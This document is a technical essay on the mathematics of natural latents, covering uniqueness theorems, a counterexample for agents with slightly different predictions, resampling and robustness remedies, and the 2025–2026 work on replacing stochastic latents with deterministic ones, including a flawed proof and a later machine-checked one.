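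Grouping also makes mediation easier to satisfy, because observables within the same group no longer have to be independent. But both agents have to use the same groups, and each group has to contain enough evidence to identify the latent by itself. Grouping partly answers the critics who said that everything depended on the choice of variables, since many divisions of the twenty flips into two large groups would work about equally well. The particles described by their centre of mass are a harder case, because the new variables mix the old ones together.

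### When there is no natural latent to find

An exact natural latent requires a quantity that one could compute from either observable with the same result every time. Any combination of X1 and X2 that would give two different results must therefore be impossible. If every combination is possible, however unlikely, the only quantity that always agrees is a constant, and a constant mediates only if X1 and X2 are independent. In real data, combinations are seldom completely impossible, so the interesting cases are approximate.

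Approximate natural latents may not exist either. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two single flips of a coin of unknown bias, which are far too few to identify the bias. More flips might solve the problem. The July 2024 essay *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a die's bias as a natural latent "to reasonable precision" when the observables are two batches of 1,000 rolls.

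How much precision is reasonable turns out to be a difficult question, as Carol's coin shows. Her two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them. She could keep more by recording which of several equal ranges the first batch's share of heads fell into, instead of just which side came up more often. But finer ranges have more boundaries, and the second batch will more often leave her unsure on which side of a boundary the first one fell. The approximate errors are:

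| Number of ranges | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Reducing one error raises the other, and flipping the coin more often doesn't help. With four times as many flips, Carol could use twice as many ranges for the same redundancy error, but the batches would share one more bit of information, so the mediation error would stay the same. So when every bias is equally likely, it seems optimistic to call the bias an approximate natural latent, at least if "approximate" means that both errors are a small fraction of a bit.

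This problem doesn't arise with the coins in the bag because there is no coin between 10% and 90%, so ten flips are nearly always enough to identify the coin. Human concepts include many whose values have gaps between them, such as species of tree, and many whose values shade into one another, and the theorem should suit the first kind better.

A tiny change in a latent can stop it being natural. Someone who has rolled a die 1,000 times might use the exact frequency of each face as the latent instead of an estimate of the die's bias. The two are numerically almost the same. But anyone who knows the exact frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the remaining roll by counting, so the rolls are no longer independent given the latent. Redundancy fails too, because 999 rolls aren't enough to determine the exact frequencies. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes people make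 with natural latents tend to be of this kind.

### What an average in bits leaves out

Suppose natural latents exist and the bound is small. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as having conditional entropy near zero, and a footnote leaves open whether this means that some fixed rule would nearly always give the right answer. It does mean this for a latent with finitely many values. If the best guess at a yes-or-no value is wrong with probability p, at least 2p bits of uncertainty remain, and the same holds with more than two values. So if H(R|M) is at most ε bits, the best guess at R is wrong in at most a fraction ε/2 of cases. Under Carol's bound of 0.12 bits, the best guess at the median by someone who knows the bias is wrong at most 6% of the time, and the actual rate is about once in 79 draws.

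The bound can't be used to identify which draws those will be. An average of 0.12 bits could mean a 1.6% chance of error in every case, or certainty in 88% of cases and a 50% chance of error in the other 12%. Carol's case is more like the second, but we know this from the table, not the theorem. Someone who knew only the 0.12 average would have no reason to be especially careful with coins that are nearly fair.

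The average also depends on which coins are used. If their biases all lie between 0.47 and 0.53, knowing the bias leaves about 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the median, roughly sixteen times as much as before. The theorem still holds for the new coins, but someone would have to recalculate the errors because the old bound doesn't apply to them. The same is true if a person or an AI picks the coins by some rule instead of at random.

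### Finding the translation

The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Jenner and colleagues had raised this problem with the earlier results. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent is a temperature scrambled by such a function, then his latent determines the temperature and the conditional entropy is zero, yet nobody could recover the temperature from it in a reasonable time. Jenner and colleagues argued that when people say two minds have the same concept, they mean that translating between them is fairly easy, and a count of bits doesn't measure that. Wentworth agreed and said that he had spent most of the previous month on the problem, but the 2025 theorem is still stated in terms of bits.

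The proof suggests one way to translate. If Bob's latent determines Alice's, then any X1 that Bob's model could generate from his latent must give the right answer. So Alice could run Bob's model forward from a given value of his latent and apply her rule f to the X1 it produces. With Carol's coin, this means taking the bias, simulating a new batch of 1,000 flips and noting its median. The result differs from the real first median about once in 56 draws, somewhat more often than the best guess would. Scrambling needn't be an obstacle, because a model that can quickly generate observations from a scrambled latent already includes a way to unscramble it.

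This method works only if one can set Bob's latent to a chosen value, run his model with that value, and state the rule for determining Alice's concept from an observation. Carol can state that rule for a median, but nobody can yet state it for happiness, and *The Pointers Problem* was largely about concepts that people can't determine from any observation. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate look for parts of the world that have natural latents and name those latents. They acknowledge that the agents would still have the hard task of working out which word goes with which latent.

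### Concepts that do more than predict

Some critics in AI alignment doubt that matching latents would be enough, even with a perfect translation. Under the theorem, two latents count as the same if they carry the same information about the observables. But people also use concepts to reflect on their own wishes and revise them, and it isn't obvious that information about X1 and X2 determines how they would do this. Two versions of "fairness" might fit everything anyone has said or done and still lead to different conclusions in a situation nobody has faced. If both versions can fit the same natural latent, an AI can't tell from the latent which one people meant.

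The critics had in mind plans for an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One reply is that such a plan doesn't need a natural latent for the answer, because the AI and the researchers need to share only the concepts in the instructions, such as what it means to start a physics simulation from the state of the Earth at a particular moment. The critic who raised the objection agreed that this sounded much more tractable. The reply is reasonable for instructions about physical things, which leave many independent traces and so have a good chance of being redundant, but it doesn't help when the instructions contain a word like "fair".

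## The 2024 counterexample for agents whose predictions differ slightly

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for small errors in the latents, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to relax this assumption by showing that if the agents' distributions are within ε bits of each other, measured by KL divergence, then their natural latents contain the same information about the observables to within some fixed multiple of ε. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a counterexample to that claim.

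### A cable that may be broken

Suppose a random million-bit message X1 goes into a cable and a million-bit string X2 comes out. If the cable works, X2 is a copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and independent of X1. Alice thinks there is only a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance, about one in a quadrillion, that the cable is broken. Bob thinks there is the same tiny chance that it works.

Alice expects to see the same million-bit string twice, and she gives each such outcome a probability of about 2⁻ᴺ, where N is one million. Bob gives each of these outcomes about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability Alice does, nearly all of it from the small chance that the cable works. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of Alice's probability to Bob's is about 50, so the KL divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's is about 50 bits. Bob expects two unrelated strings, and Alice gives each such pair 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability he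 does, so the divergence in the other direction is also about 50 bits.

Alice's natural latent is the message itself. Once she knows X1, she learns nothing more about the message from X2, so mediation holds exactly. X1 determines the message, and so does X2 unless the cable is broken, in which case a million bits remain unknown. Given X2, the average uncertainty about the message is 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, or about a billionth of a bit.

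Bob's natural latent is a constant, so it carries no information and either observable determines it. The mediation error is the information that X1 and X2 share under his distribution. This is also about a billionth of a bit, because they share information only if the cable works.

These errors are tens of millions of times smaller than the error for Carol's median. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the observables, and Bob's contains none.

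More generally, let the message have N bits and let each agent give the other's view a probability of 2⁻ᴹ. The latents then have errors of about N/2ᴹ bits, the KL divergence is about M bits each way, and the latents differ by N bits. With M = 100 and N = 2⁵⁰, the errors are about 2⁻⁵⁰ bits and the divergence is about 100 bits, but the latents differ by about a quadrillion bits. So no fixed multiple of the divergence can bound the difference between the latents.

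### Why more accurate latents don't help

The theorem requires a single distribution under which one latent mediates and the other is redundant. Alice's probabilities don't meet this requirement, because under them Bob's constant leaves nearly a million bits of shared information unexplained. The theorem then limits the uncertainty about Alice's message to about a million bits, which is correct but too loose to be useful. Raising M makes each latent more accurate, but only by making its owner more confident, which moves the two agents' predictions further apart.

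A third latent shows more clearly what has gone wrong. Call it the *received message*. It equals X1 if the two strings match, and "no signal" if they don't. The larger of each latent's errors, in bits, is roughly:

| Latent | Under Alice's probabilities | Under Bob's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The message X1 | 0.000000001 | 1,000,000 |
| A constant | 1,000,000 | 0.000000001 |
| The received message | less than 10⁻¹³ | less than 10⁻¹³ |

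For Bob, the constant and the received message are both natural latents, and they differ by about a billionth of a bit. The theorem permits this kind of non-uniqueness, and it makes no practical difference which latent Bob uses as long as his probabilities are right. Under Alice's probabilities, the same two latents differ by a million bits. Someone who checked a translation against Bob's predictions and treated the two as interchangeable would lose the entire message if the cable turned out to work.

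### How one observation changes Bob's concepts

Bob may adopt Alice's view after a single observation. Suppose he compares the first 100 bits of X1 with the first 100 bits of X2, and they all match. He had given this a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion. Nearly all of that probability came from the chance that the cable works, because a broken cable would produce a match with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Seeing the match is a 50-bit update, and it raises his odds that the cable works to 2⁵⁰ to 1, the same as Alice's. His natural latent for the rest of the two strings then changes from a constant to all of the remaining message.

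Wentworth and Lorell call an update of this size small relative to a million bits. One reader objected that the comparison means little. He imagined an experiment that decides between two rival theories of how to predict brain activity. A researcher could learn the result by skimming the abstract, studying the whole paper, or working through the raw data and repeating the experiment. These involve very different numbers of bits, and none of those numbers depends on how complicated the brain is. The objection seems right, since Alice and Bob disagree about nearly every outcome they could observe, and Wentworth and Lorell concede that the two distributions are intuitively very different.

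The failure also occurs when the agents' predictions differ only slightly. Suppose a third agent, Dana, thinks that the cable works one time in 1,000, while Bob still gives it a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is 0.0014 bits in one direction and 0.039 bits in the other. Bob's constant is still a natural latent for him. Dana's natural latent is the received message, with an error of about 0.011 bits. She expects it to be a million-bit message one time in 1,000, so it carries 1,000 bits of information on average, whereas Bob's constant carries none.

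This 1,000-bit average comes entirely from the one draw in 1,000 in which the cable works. In the other 999, Dana's latent is "no signal" and Bob's constant loses no information. How much the difference matters depends on whether anybody cares about the rare draws.

### An older form of the problem

Information theorists met a related difficulty in the 1970s. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a June 2026 essay, discusses a quantity that Gács and Körner defined in 1973, the size of the largest variable that two observers can each compute with certainty from what they see. If Alice and Bob see the same fair coin flip, that variable carries one bit. If a fresh flip replaces Bob's 1% of the time, it carries zero bits, because every combination of results is now possible and the only variable both can compute with certainty is a constant. The mutual information falls only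 from 1 bit to 0.955.

The essay calls this essentially the tiny-mixtures problem, and in both cases a small admixture does destroy a shared latent. But allowing approximate latents solves the coin problem, because Alice's result is still a natural latent for the two flips, with a redundancy error of about 0.045 bits. In the cable example the latents are already approximate, and the problem comes from having two distributions instead of one. A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, calculates exactly how small the errors can be when the observables follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, and notes that its methods cannot handle cases like the tiny mixtures.

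### Whether the jump is a mistake

Several readers of the counterexample doubted that it revealed a fault. They argued that researchers should change their concepts when an experiment settles a dispute between two theories, and that a definition of natural latents that ruled this out would be bad. Another reader compared the jump to a phase change, such as water freezing, though he said he would be more comfortable if the points where such jumps occur were very rare.

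These readers are right that Bob would be foolish to keep his constant after seeing 100 matching bits. But a translation someone made before he updated is now out of date, and they couldn't have predicted this from the small errors of Bob's old latent.

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, an October 2024 essay, calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole in the argument and offers a different reply. Agents with different distributions make different predictions, so in principle they could run an experiment to see who is right. For Alice and Bob, one draw would almost certainly be enough. Bob and Dana would probably need a few thousand draws, or a few million if Dana thought the cable worked one time in a million. An experiment also doesn't help someone who must act on the translation before the result is in.

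The readers also argued about what the example means for alignment. One took it as support for the worry, described earlier, that several concepts can fit the same natural latent. Another corrected him, pointing out that each agent in the example has its own natural latent, and that the two latents differ because the agents live in "very epistemically different worlds". This second reader doubted that the text a language model learns from differs from a person's experience in this way. The first replied that the hope had been to identify a concept just by specifying which observables it concerns, without comparing everything the two agents believe about them. The example shows that specifying the observables isn't enough in general. Whether human and AI training differ in a way that causes this problem is an empirical question, and neither reader offered measurements.

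### Keeping both hypotheses

Perhaps a realistic agent would never work out a single latent for the whole mixture. The reader who gave the brain example pointed out that people torn between two incompatible theories don't average them into one ontology, but keep an ontology for each and a probability for which is right. He cited the advice that averaging is fine for setting betting odds, but someone making plans has to choose between the models or prepare for both.

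This reply works very well in the cable example. If Alice and Bob each keep both hypotheses, they can both use the received message, which is natural under either distribution. They then share a concept, which Dana can also use, and disagree only about how often it takes each value.

The definition of a natural latent doesn't require Bob to do this. His constant also qualifies, and a mind with limited memory has little reason to maintain a million-bit variable for a case to which it assigns a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. Bob would also need to have thought of the possibility that the cable works. An AI that has discovered new physics may be using hypotheses that no human has thought of, in which case the human has no second ontology to use.

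### Other measures of distance

Since very different distributions can have a modest KL divergence, one could measure the distance between them differently. Wentworth and Lorell considered this but were reluctant, because they hope to connect the theory to thermodynamics, where KL divergence fits naturally. A reader suggested that two models should count as close if they recommend the same actions. By that standard Alice and Bob are far apart, since she would send a message down the cable and he would repair it first. The reader did not define the standard precisely.

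In October 2025, Lorell used the Jensen–Shannon divergence for a different theorem. It measures how much information one draw gives about which of two distributions it came from, if both were equally likely beforehand, so it can never exceed one bit. Alice's and Bob's predictions are almost exactly one bit apart, nearly the maximum, so it is less surprising that their latents don't match. But the result that Wentworth and Lorell had wanted still fails under this measure. The difference between the latents grows with the length of the message while the divergence stays below one bit, so no fixed multiple of the divergence can limit that difference.

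Bob and Dana are only 0.0005 bits apart even on this measure, but their latents still differ by 1,000 bits. Making that difference look small would also require a different way of comparing latents, such as counting how often the best guess is wrong, which here is once in 1,000 draws. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell leaves open which measure of error is right.

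### Latents built by resampling

Another remedy is to require a particular natural latent instead of accepting any that meets the conditions. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to build one from the distribution alone. The method draws a new value for each observable at random from its distribution given all the other observables, and the set of new values is the latent. If the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same die, the method replaces the first batch by estimating the die's bias from the other two, picking a bias at random in line with that estimate, and simulating 500 new rolls. The new batch still reflects the die's bias but not the chance variation in the original rolls.

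If any good natural latent exists, the resampled latent is not much worse. Its errors are at most nine times one of the original latent's errors plus seven times the other. The proof requires at least three observables, although the researchers who wrote it expected that it could be extended to two.

The cable example has only two observables, so each agent draws a new X1 given X2 and a new X2 given X1. Alice's resampled latent is nearly always the same message twice, while Bob's is nearly always two unrelated random strings, because he thinks X1 and X2 are independent. Their latents still differ by about a million bits. But Wentworth and Lorell calculated that the agents agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the latent implies about the observables.

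Alice and Bob interpret the latent similarly for the values that Alice expects, but very differently for the values that Bob expects. If the latent is the same string twice, Bob also concludes that X1 and X2 were both that string, because two random strings would practically never match. Now suppose the latent is two different strings, a and b. Bob learns almost nothing about X1 and X2 from this, but Alice would be almost certain that each of them was either a or b, and would give Bob's reading a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A gap of 100 bits is small compared with a million, but Alice and Bob still disagree completely about what this value means.

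In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a bound that applies to any two distributions. Let P and Q be the agents' distributions over n observables X, and let X′ be the resampled latent. Averaged over the values of X′ that the first agent expects, the bound works out to

E[ D(P(X|X′) ‖ Q(X|X′)) ] ≤ (n + 1) × D(P‖Q)

Each agent makes n draws to build the latent, and the rules they use for any one draw differ by at most D(P‖Q) on average. The observables contribute another D(P‖Q), so the total is at most (n + 1) × D(P‖Q). For Alice and Bob, this bound is 3 × 50 = 150 bits, and the actual gap is about 100. For Bob and Dana, the bound is at most 0.12 bits, a useful guarantee that ordinary natural latents could not provide.

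Wentworth and Lorell called the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of observables. With 1,000 observables, a divergence of 0.04 bits allows a gap of 40 bits. They recommended using only a few variables at a time. They also expected that someone could improve the bound, because the proof also includes the agents' disagreement about how likely each value of the latent is. That disagreement is usually much larger than the gap they wanted to measure.

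The guarantee is also narrower than the one in the original theorem. It covers what each value of the latent implies, averaged over the values that one agent expects. It doesn't ensure that either agent's latent can be computed from the other's, so an agent could know what each value of a concept implies without being able to tell which value it has now.

### Latents that stay natural when the mixture changes

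Wentworth and Lorell also considered defining natural latents by the true distribution of the environment, so that both agents would look for latents that are natural under the same distribution. But neither agent can observe that distribution directly. Each would have to rely on its own estimate, and the original problem was that these estimates differ.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, from August 2024, addresses the problem with a theorem about latents that are natural under many distributions at once. It opens with the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. If a latent is natural under a weighted mixture of several distributions whatever the weights are, it must be natural under each distribution separately, since one could put all the weight on that distribution. The theorem requires a weaker condition, that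 small changes in the weights leave the error unchanged to a first approximation. If the error under the mixture is ε, the error under a distribution with weight α is then at most ε/α.

One reader explained the idea with pictures of red cars and red apples. If 99% of the pictures show cars, the natural latent is roughly "car". If the latent has to work for every mixture of the two, it can't include anything specific to cars or apples, so only "red" is left.

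This condition would rule out Bob's constant, because raising the weight on the working cable by 0.001 raises the constant's error by about 1,000 bits. The received message's error never exceeds one bit, whatever the weights are. Requiring robustness therefore selects the received message, which is the latent that Alice, Bob and Dana can share.

The bound is much less useful when the weight is tiny. Dividing a billionth of a bit by a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ gives about a million bits, so even a latent that met the condition could fail completely in the unlikely case. Using the theorem also requires listing the distributions in advance, and the dangerous one may be missing.

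### The version based on program length

None of this had restored the original guarantee by September 2025, when the paper with the uniqueness theorem appeared. In the discussion of the paper, a reader hoped that the theorem would still hold if two agents' predictions were only roughly equal. In that case, if a superintelligence were not much better than humanity at predicting some part of the world, its concepts for that part would have to correspond roughly to human ones. Wentworth answered that the theorems are not always robust to small differences in predictions.

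Another reader proposed that a person and an AI start with the same predictions about some future events, and that the AI then learn more about them. The person could work out the value of their own concept from the AI's latent without observing the events. This would work if all the conditions held exactly, because new evidence can't break a rule that has no exceptions. But Wentworth expected such updates to run into the robustness problem. If the AI learns something that had probability p, the average error among the remaining possibilities can grow by a factor of up to 1/p. Bob's 50-bit update could turn an error of a billionth of a bit into a million bits.

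Wentworth said that a version of natural latents based on the length of computer programs could get around the problem to some extent. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* explains this version through a story about a customer and a bartender. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealised predictors that consider every possible program and give more weight to shorter ones. The customer points at somebody else's drink and asks for one of those. The puzzle is how the two can mean the same kind of drink after so little communication.

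In this version the observables are particular strings of data, x₁ to xₙ, and there are no probabilities. A latent Λ is a string that helps a computer to reproduce them. It mediates if Λ, together with a separate note for each xᵢ, is nearly the shortest possible description of all the data. It is redundant if, for each xᵢ taken alone, Λ and a note are nearly the shortest description of that xᵢ. If Λ mediates to within ε bits and another string Λ′ is redundant to within ε′ bits, then

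K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

Here K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that produces Λ′ from Λ, and K(x) is the length of the shortest description of the data. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor. If both strings meet both conditions, a short program converts either into the other, so the customer and the bartender have nearly the same summary of what makes something that drink.

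This version has no predictions for the agents to differ over. If Alice and Bob have the same two strings in front of them, they can see whether the strings match, and the dispute about the cable no longer matters.

A participant in the 2025 discussion objected that this hardly avoids the problem, because the theorem assumes that both agents have observed the same data. One agent may know something extra, but the error terms must then include the length of that extra knowledge. The objection is strong because the counterexample concerns agents who disagree about data they have not yet seen, and this version applies only after they have seen it. The essay also assumes that the customer and the bartender use the same computer, rely only on background knowledge that each expects the other to have, and already agree on what counts as a single drink.

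The bound also includes a logarithm, which is about 20 bits for a million bits of incompressible data, before multiplying by a constant that nobody has worked out. An error of that size is tolerable for a recipe thousands of bits long, but it makes the bound useless for a yes-or-no concept such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Anything an AI knows about the vault that its owners don't would also add to the error.

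## Whether noisy latents can be replaced by nearly deterministic ones, 2025 to 2026

The uniqueness theorem covers only latents that each observable nearly determines, and many good explanations don't meet that condition. Suppose Alice and Bob both keep track of which coin came out of the bag and was flipped in two batches of ten, X1 and X2. Alice's latent also includes 100 coin tosses she made at home, and Bob's includes 100 tosses of his own. The extra tosses are unrelated to X1 and X2, so both latents still make the two batches independent. But someone who knows Bob's latent is missing at least 100 bits of Alice's.

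Latents like these are *stochastic* natural latents, but the theorem is about *deterministic* ones. They meet only the weaker redundancy condition from the 2023 essay, which is that one can ignore either observable without losing information about the latent. The redundancy errors of a stochastic latent Λ are therefore I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1), whereas those of a deterministic latent are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). Alice's tosses add 100 bits to each of these entropies and nothing to the mutual informations.

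According to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, if two stochastic latents meet the conditions exactly, one can generate the first from the second by adding noise independent of everything else. This preserves all the information about the observables, but it doesn't recover the actual value of Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents in a 2024 version of their paper and later complained of an "ugly and confusing caveat" that ran throughout it.

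A deterministic latent could serve as a common reference point. Call it Γ. By the uniqueness argument, any latent that mediates nearly determines Γ, so Alice and Bob can each work out Γ, here the coin itself, from their own noisy latents. A similar argument limits what the noisy latent still reveals about the observables once Γ is known:

I(Λ;X1,X2|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Γ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

If all these errors are small, the rest of Alice's latent is close to pure noise. The plan depends on a good Γ existing whenever a good Λ does.

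### The bounty and the first proof

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, some deterministic latent has errors of perhaps 2ε or 3ε. They already knew that a deterministic latent exists when the errors are exactly zero. In that case, the possible combinations of the observables X1 and X2 fall into separate blocks, with no value of either observable appearing in more than one block. Within each block, X1 and X2 are independent, so the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. This argument doesn't cover small errors, because the blocks can then overlap.

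A coin's bias shows why this isn't obvious. Its first few digits are easy to estimate from a long batch of flips, but its later digits are practically noise. One reader suggested keeping the early digits and dropping the rest. Wentworth replied that the first digit alone would leave too much of the agreement between the batches unexplained, but that choosing the right cut-off was one of the main approaches he would try. For Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias has a total error of about one bit, made up of half a bit of redundancy error from each batch, with no mediation error. The best cut-off considered earlier, which sorts the first batch into 16 ranges, has a total error of about 1.3 bits.

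Nobody claimed the money. In August, Wentworth and Lorell announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they had solved the problem themselves, with a ninefold increase in error. Their proof had three steps:

1. Redraw the latent at random using only one of the observables. The new latent meets one redundancy condition exactly, and they believed that its other two errors were at most 9ε.
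2. Among the latents that meet that condition exactly, take one whose remaining errors are as small as possible, in the sense that nobody could reduce one without increasing the other.
3. Use calculus to show that if two values of this latent can occur with the same value of the chosen observable, merging them doesn't increase any error. After all such mergers, the observable determines the latent.

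The first step relies on a symmetry among the three conditions. Each requires two of the variables X1, X2 and Λ to be independent given the third, so Wentworth and Lorell could take a result showing that redrawing preserves one condition and reuse it for another.

### The flaw that Harwood and Gillen found

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen planned to try for the bounty but instead began working through the published proof, hoping to lower the factor of nine. After about 20 hours, they found that its first step was wrong.

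The step relied on an earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. KL divergence is awkward to add up over several steps because, unlike with a distance, the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R can sum to less than the divergence from P to R. Wentworth and Lorell avoided this problem by shrinking the differences between distributions until KL divergence became proportional to the square of an ordinary distance. They did this by scaling down the probability of nearly every outcome and moving the removed probability onto a single outcome.

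This makes the differences small in absolute terms but not in relative terms. If an outcome has probability 0.002 under one distribution and 0.001 under another, the first probability is still twice the second after both are divided by a million. The approximation requires this ratio to be close to one, and scaling doesn't change it.

Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample, a distribution with nearly all its probability on one outcome, for which redrawing the latent multiplied the larger redundancy error by more than ten. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it to show that the multiplier can be arbitrarily large. Some of the examples use probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle reliably. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their own searches and attributed them to rounding errors. Their searches had otherwise found a factor of at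 most about eight, which looked like good support for a proven limit of nine.

At the time, Wentworth and Lorell thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. They had written the September 2025 paper believing that its restriction to deterministic latents lost no generality, and they had to withdraw that claim, though the flaw didn't affect the uniqueness theorem. The counterexample also left the bounty question open, since a good deterministic latent might exist even if one can't reach it by redrawing a stochastic one.

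### How much noise helps in small cases

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen searched for distributions where every deterministic latent is much worse than the best stochastic one. They reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that when X1 and X2 each have two values, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic latent. With three values each, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79, although the computer often got stuck on latents that weren't the best.

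In the worst case they found, X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 copies it, except that 11% of the time X2 comes out the other way. Two deterministic latents are tied for best. A constant has no redundancy error but leaves all 0.5 bits of mutual information between the flips unexplained. A copy of X1 explains all of it, but someone who sees only X2 is left with 0.5 bits of uncertainty about X1.

The best stochastic latent records the value of the two flips 95% of the time when they match, and the opposite value the other 5%. When they differ, it records a random bit. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and each redundancy error is about 0.10, for a total of 0.275. Unlike Alice's tosses at home, this noise can't be removed without making the errors larger.

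In this example, the best deterministic latent also changes abruptly. Copying one of the flips is best when they disagree slightly less than 11% of the time, but a constant is best when they disagree slightly more often. Even when copying is best, there is no reason to choose X1 over X2, and copies of the two differ in 11% of draws. Choosing the deterministic latent with the smallest error is therefore not always a stable way to pick a shared concept, though the instability here occurs at errors of half a bit, which is far too large for a translation.

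Harwood and Gillen nearly proved the limit of 1.82 for pairs of fair coin flips. The only missing step was showing that the stochastic latent they had found was the best possible. They hoped to prove the general case by comparing every stochastic latent with either a constant or a copy of one observable. A reader showed that this can't work, using the example of two strings of 2,000 random bits whose first 1,000 bits are identical and whose other bits are unrelated. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but a constant and a copy each have an error of 1,000 bits, so a general proof would need a way to construct latents like the shared half.

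### How small the errors can be

In July 2026, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* asked how good a latent can be if any amount of noise is allowed. It starts from an identity that holds for every distribution and every latent:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. On the right, the first two terms together measure how much more information the latent carries about the observables than the observables share with each other, and the last term is the mediation error. So the total redundancy error increases with any extra information the latent carries and with any dependence between the observables that it leaves unexplained.

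Some redundancy error can be unavoidable. In 1975 the information theorist Aaron Wyner studied the simplest variable that makes two observables independent once it is known. For two coin flips that disagree 10% of the time, this variable is a hidden fair coin, which each flip copies independently with a 5.3% chance of error. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* reports that the flips share 0.531 bits, but the hidden coin carries 0.873 bits about them. The redundancy errors of any latent that fully explains the agreement between these flips must therefore total at least 0.342 bits.

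For two observables with a joint bell-shaped distribution and correlation ρ, the essay gives the whole trade-off. If the mediation error is γ bits, the larger redundancy error can't be below

½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)], where r = √(1 − 2^(−2γ))

Here r is the correlation at which two such variables would share exactly γ bits. With ρ = 0.8, the observables share 0.74 bits. Explaining all of that results in a redundancy error of 0.42 bits per observable, but leaving 0.05 bits unexplained reduces the error to 0.26 bits.

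As ρ approaches one, the error from requiring a full explanation rises to half a bit, but it drops to zero when the observables are identical. The essay calls this drop a cliff, and it also appears with a coin of unknown bias. However many flips are in the first batch, a second batch of the same size halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. Balancing the two kinds of error gives a better latent, but for nearly identical observables both errors are still at least about 0.21 bits.

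This confirms the suspicion that Carol's trade-off raised. For quantities that vary smoothly, no latent has both errors close to zero, so choosing better ranges would not have solved her problem. This minimum error matters less when the batches share more information, though. Carol's batches share 3.9 bits, and batches of a million flips would share about 9, while the error from a full explanation stays at half a bit.

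The mathematics doesn't support the essay's conclusion that an AI's version of any shared concept must differ from the human one by some remainder. In the essay, Alice and Bob watch a room through different cameras, and the remainder is whatever one camera can't reveal about a single latent. But in the uniqueness theorem, both agents make predictions about both observables. They could both use the exact bias of the coin and agree perfectly, even though neither batch of flips identifies it. The floor does limit how much agreement the theorem can guarantee. For nearly identical bell-shaped observables, the three errors of any latent add up to at least 0.62 bits, so if Alice and Bob each have a natural latent, the theorem's bound must be at least that large in one direction or the other.

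The *Introduction* to the same series claims that the trade-off settles the bounty question for bell-shaped distributions, with the deterministic latents' errors at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latents' errors. It adds that the real world doesn't follow such distributions, even approximately.

### The machine-checked proof of August 2026

In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof for all finite distributions. There is a constant C such that, for any X1 and X2 with finitely many values, some function Γ of the two satisfies

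I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic latent, and the bracket is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant doesn't depend on how many values the observables have or how they are distributed. Lorell's first value for it was 1,771.

He replaced the old proof with a new one, which he spent about a month getting AI models to write in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. He published no version in ordinary prose because he thought the argument too ugly to read. A tightened version relies heavily on *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation possible between a function of X1 and a function of X2, and on a standard inequality for bounding averages of products. Nobody has yet given an intuitive account of why the theorem is true, and there is no simple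 recipe for constructing Γ.

Given what had happened to the first proof, readers asked whether the AI models had proved the right statement. Someone had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement, without AI. They connected Lorell's proof to that version, and the proof also passed a stricter checker. This is much better evidence than the 2025 proof had. A checker can't verify that a formal statement captures what people meant, but two separately written versions of the statement agreed.

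Contributors soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. One of them also had a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number. Lorell had expected from numerical tests that the true value for two observables was about 1.84, but a contributor has since posted a formal proof that it is at least 1.948.

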